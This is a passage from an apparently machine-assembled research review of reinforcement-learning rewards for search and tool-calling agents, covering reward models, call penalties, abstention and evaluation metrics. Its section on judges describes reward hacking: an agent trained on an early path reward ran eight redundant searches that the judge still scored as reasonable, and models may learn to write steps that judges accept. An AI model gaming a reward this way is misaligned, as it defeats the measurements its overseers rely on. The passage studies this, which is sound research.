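| B, location of McComb | 0.2 | −1.53 | 0 |
| D, unsuccessful search | 0.4 | −0.84 | −1.41 |

Normalizing all calls together gives B's third call a strong negative value, which creates an incentive to stop after two calls. Normalizing by turn removes that incentive, because the values in each turn average zero. But no other rollout has a second or third call, so B's second and third calls each get a value of zero, and the wasted search is not penalized.

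A token's advantage is then the rollout's ordinary outcome advantage plus 0.01 times the normalized scores for its own call and all later ones. Unlike HiPRAG and the path reward, this gives different calls in one rollout different advantages. Because the weight is so small, the scores matter most when every rollout in a group has the same outcome.

With PPO, Ma and colleagues add the raw scores without subtracting an average. Since scores are never negative, an extra call can raise the reward but never lower it, and a large weight led to too much tool use. The same reward model can therefore reduce or increase the number of calls, depending on how the training algorithm handles its scores.

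Normalizing by turn gave 42.47% accuracy, compared with 41.18% for normalizing together. In the Search-R1 set-up with GRPO, the reward model raised average accuracy from 42.3% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.9% to 48.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On mathematics with Python, the gains were 2.2 and 1.5 points. The method aims more at accuracy than at reducing calls, and the number of calls stayed fairly stable. The best result required both labels. Rewarding only reasonable arguments led to excessive calls, while rewarding only progress reduced the number of calls but may have made them less careful.

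### Invented and malformed calls

Software can detect some bad calls without a judge. The format reward that Long and colleagues use is positive only if every call names a registered tool and has valid arguments, and the model causes no error. A rule like this catches a call to a clock function that doesn't exist, but not the factory agent's invented station identifier, because the identifier was valid text.

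*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (ICML 2025), gives the model more ways to avoid a bad call. The agent can ask the user for missing information or switch to other tools when none of the current ones fits. The method combines supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization instead of using group-based training, so it has no group advantages to adjust.

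The idea could carry over to GRPO if some training tasks lacked a suitable tool and the model earned more reward for asking than for inventing a call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, preference training reduced invented calls but also lowered scores on ordinary tool tasks, so any such reward would have to be tested on both kinds of task.

### Who decides, and how models please the judge

The methods differ widely in what they trust and how much checking they require.

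| Method | What decides | Checking during training |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO | HHEM-2.1, using supplied passages | Every sentence |
| Binary reward | Qwen3-32B, using stored web pages | Each response once |
| HiPRAG | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini | Every step, plus a new answer for every search |
| Path reward | Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the path, Qwen3-VL-Plus applies it | Every call, before and after |
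| Tool-call Reward Model | A 3-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels | Every call |
| R² | The agent's own probabilities | One call per rollout, with four crops |

Checking a whole response at once made the binary reward two to four times as fast to compute as VeriScore, but it still required four copies of the 32-billion-parameter judge. R² needs even less compute per check because it scores existing text without generating any.

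The signal $d$ is only a rough guide to whether a call is necessary. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label calls as necessary or redundant. $d$ ranked a necessary call above a redundant one 77% of the time on one benchmark and 64% on another, where chance would give 50%. When they computed $d$ with noise instead of random crops, 62% of the lowest-scoring fifth of calls were redundant on the first benchmark, but only 19% on the second. Gemini's labels are uncertain too, since they agreed with a human's on 74% of 93 calls.

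Long and colleagues report a much better figure, with a human reviewer agreeing with their judge in 97 of 100 cases. But those cases came from grading answers and labeling finished rollouts. The review did not cover the verdicts that made up the reward, such as whether a call pursued a goal on the path, which may be harder to get right.

How much a judge's error matters depends on the reward. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound statements. A response with ten sound statements then has a 40% chance of at least one false objection, which is enough to lose the entire binary reward. In HiPRAG, one false objection among ten steps lowers a correct rollout's reward by only 0.04.

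Random errors in a reward average out over many rollouts, but training reinforces behavior that exploits systematic ones. The clearest case is an early version of the path reward, which rewarded the agent for pursuing a goal but not for obtaining the information, and did not penalize repetition. Its process reward climbed to about 1.6 late in training while the reward for correct answers collapsed. The agent averaged 5.36 calls per question, and accuracy on search tasks fell to 34.6%, compared with 59.4% for the full reward. When asked for the game Stray's release date on the Nintendo Switch, the agent found it with its first search and then ran eight more. The judge made no mistake in that run, because each call did look like a reasonable attempt to find the date, and that was what the reward measured.

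A collapse like this is visible because accuracy falls with it. A milder version would be harder to notice in HiPRAG, which uses the same two judges to compute the reward during training and the over-search and under-search rates afterwards. If the model has learned to write steps that these judges accept, both rates improve even if its searching doesn't. The 6-point accuracy gain and the number of searches are better evidence because they don't depend on the judges.

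## Do fewer tool calls and fewer false answers go together?

Skipping a search can prevent a false answer when the passages would have misled the model, as they did on the question about Arline Burks Gant. It can also cause one if the model needed the passages and guesses instead. Which happens more often depends on the questions and on how training discourages calls.

### Four methods on the same questions

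Chen and colleagues compared their method, AKBE, with ordinary GRPO and with two methods that change the reward. OTC-PO reduces the reward for a correct answer as the number of calls rises, and β-GRPO gives no reward for a correct answer after a low-confidence search. The table gives exact match (EM) in percent, then calls per question.

| Model | Method | Multi-hop | Single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
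| Qwen3-4B | GRPO (Search-R1) | 45.40 / 3.16 | 54.97 / 1.41 |
| | OTC-PO | 41.27 / 2.06 | 54.90 / 1.02 |
| | β-GRPO | 46.39 / 3.01 | 55.30 / 1.53 |
| | AKBE | 46.82 / 2.60 | 55.90 / 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO (Search-R1) | 43.19 / 3.77 | 53.96 / 1.05 |
| | OTC-PO | 40.72 / 1.56 | 53.89 / 1.00 |
| | β-GRPO | 45.13 / 3.34 | 54.35 / 1.03 |
| | AKBE | 45.24 / 2.94 | 54.59 / 1.00 |

On single-hop questions, OTC-PO reduced both models to about one search per question with almost no loss of accuracy. On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-4B made 110 fewer calls per hundred questions but also gave about four fewer correct answers. The reward gave no credit for abstaining, so most of those four probably became false answers. Accuracy fell most on HotpotQA, where exact match dropped from 44.80 to 38.74.

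AKBE and β-GRPO reduced both tool calls and errors on multi-hop questions, so fewer calls can go together with fewer errors. But OTC-PO, which cut the most calls, also made the most errors.

Whether its savings are worth the errors depends on the price of a call. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a false answer costs $k$, and every lost answer becomes a false one. For Qwen3-4B on multi-hop questions, OTC-PO is then better than GRPO only if the price $c$ of a call satisfies

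$$c > \frac{0.0413\,(1+k)}{1.10}$$

With $k = 1$, a call would have to cost more than 0.075, about a thirteenth of the value of a correct answer. OTC-PO would be better than AKBE only if a call cost more than a fifth of that value. Searching a local copy of Wikipedia surely costs less than that for most purposes, though a call to a paid expert service might not.

### Why do the two papers disagree about OTC-PO?

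Wang and colleagues, who developed OTC-PO, report that it keeps accuracy "comparable". Chen and colleagues seem to reach a different result mainly because their baseline was stronger. On HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter model, Wang's GRPO baseline scored 34.1 and OTC-PO scored 36.6. In Chen's comparison, the baseline scored 46.64 and OTC-PO scored 42.16. Both scores were higher than in Wang's paper, but the baseline's rose by far more. An agent that has learned to search well can lose more accuracy when training discourages searching.

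Wang and colleagues' results also vary across five test sets outside the training data. With GRPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, OTC-PO raised EM on TriviaQA from 57.8 to 59.7 and cut the average number of calls per question from 1.70 to 0.43, which means the model answered at least 57% of the questions without searching. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions need several facts, calls fell from 2.52 to 0.94, but EM also fell, from 34.0 to 31.1.

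With PPO, the same model gained accuracy on all five sets while making at most about half as many calls. But the PPO baseline was very wasteful, making 4.29 calls per question on MuSiQue. This is above the stated limit of four, so the count may include attempts that the program refused. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO lost accuracy on four sets and stayed level on the fifth. The table appears to contain a copying error, since the GRPO baselines of both sizes have identical scores and call counts on Bamboogle.

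Average accuracy can stay about the same while many individual answers change. With PPO on Natural Questions, OTC-PO barely changed the larger model's exact match (EM) score. But on 6.45% of the questions OTC-PO was right and the baseline was wrong, and on 6.92% the reverse was true.

The prompts may also have differed. Wang and colleagues told their model to make every search count, whereas the standard prompt from Chen and colleagues allows the model to search as often as it wants. They took each rival method's settings from its own paper, but don't say whether those settings included the prompt.

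Chen and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome. They tried six values of AKBE's loss weight on the multi-hop benchmarks used in the comparison, and for the baselines they reported the checkpoint with the highest average EM on the test sets. Under these conditions, AKBE's lead over β-GRPO, 0.43 points for one model and 0.11 for the other, is too small to be strong evidence that AKBE is better.

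OTC-PO's lower scores on multi-hop questions are more credible because SAAS and LightSearcher found that their own search penalties also lowered scores on HotpotQA.

### When the question has no answer

Those benchmarks all use questions with known answers, which a search may help find. Xie and colleagues also tested questions that a search can't help answer. Their benchmark, OverSearchQA, contains 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Of these, some ask about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some omit necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each group also has answerable questions of similar length and subject, so a model can't spot the unanswerable ones by their style.

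The researchers ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. The table gives the average change when the models gained access to search.

| Type of question | Correct answers, answerable half | Abstentions, unanswerable half |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
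| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing information | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that search improves answers but harms abstention, which falls by 12.8% in relative terms. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate on unanswerable questions dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models went from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. The same eight models gained 12.6 points on the answerable questions, so search reduced the total number of wrong responses even on a test where half the questions have no answer.

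The clearest evidence that extra searches do harm comes from Xie and colleagues, who raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at a limit of about seven, but the model kept abstaining less often on unanswerable ones as the limit rose. A limit of about seven would have reduced both searches and false answers without lowering accuracy.

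The content of the passages helps explain why. Models abstained 16–20% of the time when everything they retrieved for an unanswerable question seemed to support some answer, and 89–99% of the time when the passages contained only signs that the question had no answer. These groups contain different questions, so the passages may not explain the whole gap. Passages with signs that a question had no answer made up only 13–22% of the results, because reference works mostly record what people know. An agent that keeps searching is therefore more likely to find a plausible wrong answer than a statement that nobody knows.

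### Saving calls by abstaining sooner

For unanswerable questions, fewer tool calls and fewer false answers should go together, since the best response is to abstain without searching. Xie and colleagues tested this with prompts alone. Adding examples of good abstention to the prompt raised the average abstention rate of six models from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. The weighted number of tokens per correct response fell from 733 to 584, partly because more responses were correct, but the weighted number per question also fell by roughly 13%. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, from 828 to 270 tokens per correct response, though it lost 4.2 points of accuracy.

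A reward could teach the same behavior if training included unanswerable questions and counted abstaining as correct. For the question about the president in 2075, OTC-PO's formula would then give 1 for abstaining at once and 0.59 for abstaining after three searches. OTC-PO's original training sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, don't teach this because every question in them has a reference answer.

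Adding unanswerable questions has unpredictable effects, however. *To Answer or to Abstain* added them to the training questions of a search agent that received a right-or-wrong reward. When the agent learned from scratch, it abstained on 6.0% of the test questions when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and on 52.2% when 30% were. Its accuracy was 30.5% at the 30% level, compared with 47.2% with no unanswerable questions. An agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions when 30% of its training questions were unanswerable, possibly because it rarely abstained at the start and so training had few abstentions to reinforce.

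When an answer exists but the agent has not found it, the agent may need to search more to avoid giving a false one. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains one component to search and another to write the answer, and the second can abstain if there is too little evidence. The paper suggests that a deployed system could respond to an abstention by starting another round of searches. Such a system would give fewer false answers by making more calls, and a penalty on every call would discourage those extra searches.

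### Fewer calls as a sign of skill

In some experiments, better agents make fewer calls even though they aren't rewarded for doing so. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to solve hard problems with a code interpreter. They compared three versions of GRPO and found two styles of tool use. The strongest agents reasoned at length before each call and made few calls, over 70% of which succeeded. Weaker agents made many quick calls, which succeeded much less often.

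Their reward favored tool calls. It gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 for each call up to a cap. In the Curious group, if the cap isn't reached, this reward gives advantages of about +0.90 for A, +1.09 for B, −1.04 for C and −0.95 for D, so B, with three searches, gets a higher advantage than A, with one. The more successful training recipes added a penalty for overlong responses, which may have offset some of the bonus.

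The comparison doesn't show that making fewer calls causes better results. A capable model needs fewer retries because its code works the first time. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best recipe scored 70.93% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and the plainest scored 54.7%, but the two recipes differed in the clipping rule as well as the length penalty. The success rate measures whether calls ran correctly, so it doesn't directly measure false answers.

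An agent may also make few calls because it has stopped using its tools. When Yu and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-4B already trained to reason at length, its calls fell almost to zero during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning restored the calls and improved its results, but only to about the level of the model without the earlier reasoning training.

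### Calls that matter only during training

Tool calls can help train an agent even if they are useless to the finished agent. Kim and colleagues' agent nearly stopped using its zoom tool while its accuracy rose. They also tried a bonus for tool use. In two further runs, they added an entropy term, which encourages the model to vary its word choices whenever they become too predictable.

| Training | Accuracy | Rollouts with a tool, start → end |
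|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 59.2% | 20% → 2% |
| No tool available | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for tool use | 59.9% | 20% → 100% |
| Entropy term | 62.9% | 20% → 3% |
| Entropy term, no tool available | 57.8% | 0% |

The bonus made the agent use the tool in every rollout but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The agent mostly zoomed in on the same areas repeatedly. It made about three times as many crops as the agent without the bonus, but the regions it selected for a given question overlapped just as much. On a second test of depth perception, training with the bonus lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.5%.

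Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding that supports learning and can then be removed. The 1.1-point difference between ordinary training with and without the tool is weak support for this, since it could come from chance variation between runs. The results with the entropy term are stronger support, because the agent scored 5.1 points higher when the tool was available during training than when it wasn't, even though it hardly used the tool by the end. Applying the entropy term for only the first 60 of about 100 steps lowered the score only from 62.9% to 62.5%, so the benefit arose mostly early on.

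If this holds for other tools, penalizing calls is most harmful at the start of training. SAAS provides some support, because its agent did worse when the penalty applied from the first step. The zoom experiments used multiple-choice questions and did not reward abstention, so they can't show whether exploring with a tool also makes an agent more honest.

### What the scores leave out

Exact match (EM), the usual metric, counts an abstention as an error. If a penalty on tool calls leads one agent to guess wrongly and another to say "I don't know", their EM scores fall by the same amount, although only the first gives the user false information. EM therefore can't show whether reducing calls makes an agent less honest or only less helpful.

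It also affects which abilities researchers report. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* found that its system abstained much more sensibly than Search-R1, but switched abstention off for the main evaluation to compare the system with others under standard scoring. Search-R1 has no way to abstain, so for the abstention comparison the paper counted it as abstaining if it was still searching when it reached the turn limit.

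Tool productivity, the number of correct answers per call, has the opposite fault, since it can be high for an agent that makes few calls but gets most answers wrong. It grows without limit as calls approach zero. An agent that answers 20% of its questions correctly and searches on one in a hundred has a productivity of 20. OTC-PO's 7-billion-parameter model had a productivity of 0.448 on Natural Questions, although its accuracy was more than twice that agent's. The measure also counts correct answers that came from memory, without a search. On TriviaQA, that model's figures work out to 1.39 correct answers per call, so some of its correct answers must have involved no call. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, OTC-PO has the highest productivity on multi-hop questions for both models, and the lowest EM of the four methods in the table.

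*To Answer or to Abstain* proposes a score that does separate abstentions from errors. It takes the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions that the agent answered. If $N$ is the number of questions, $N_c$ the number of correct answers and $N_r$ the number of abstentions, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2N_c}{2N - N_r}$$

Abstaining raises the score slightly if the answer would have been wrong and lowers it by more if the answer would have been right. On a large test, abstaining raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is below half the agent's score, $F/2$. The best agent scored 0.585, so its threshold is about 0.29. A user who considers a false answer as bad as a correct one is good would want a threshold of 0.5, so the score favors agents that answer at lower confidence than that user would want, and it doesn't account for the number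 of tool calls.

A fuller comparison would report correct answers, false answers, abstentions and calls separately, so that readers could decide how much each matters. The experiments so far usually leave out at least one of these. The TruthRL experiments measured false answers and abstentions, but the model made no calls. The main results of *To Answer or to Abstain* are for an agent that searches, but they don't include how often. The papers on OTC-PO and AKBE report the number of calls but combine false answers and abstentions. Xie and colleagues measured both honesty and cost, but only in models that were already trained, so their results can't show the effect of any particular reward.

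### Small models, fixed corpora and single runs

Most of the training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models store more facts, so they should be able to skip more searches safely, but they don't necessarily skip the right ones. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which is dozens of times larger than most of the trained agents, abstained on only 52.5% of the unanswerable questions when it had search, compared with 49.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled its cost per correct response, but its abstention rate fell slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions.

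In most of these experiments, the search tool uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Xie and colleagues gave six models four different sources and showed how much the source can matter.

| Source | Correct answers | Abstentions | Weighted tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
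| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

The noisy text hardly changed accuracy, but each correct response took 3.6 times the resources, mainly because the models kept searching. A penalty tuned on clean Wikipedia passages, where one search is often enough, could therefore be too strict for an agent with a worse source. Live web search gave the best accuracy and the lowest rate of abstention, so an agent that abstains when it should on a fixed corpus may do so less often on the open web.

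Few of the comparisons allow for chance differences between training runs. The test of GDPO against summed rewards averaged five runs, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report repeated training runs, and Wang and colleagues give a single result for each setting in their main tables. Yu and colleagues average 32 attempts at each problem, and Kim and colleagues average eight, but all the attempts come from one finished model. Averaging them reduces the noise in that model's score but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out. Gaps of a point or less between methods are common in this field, and they may disappear if training is repeated.
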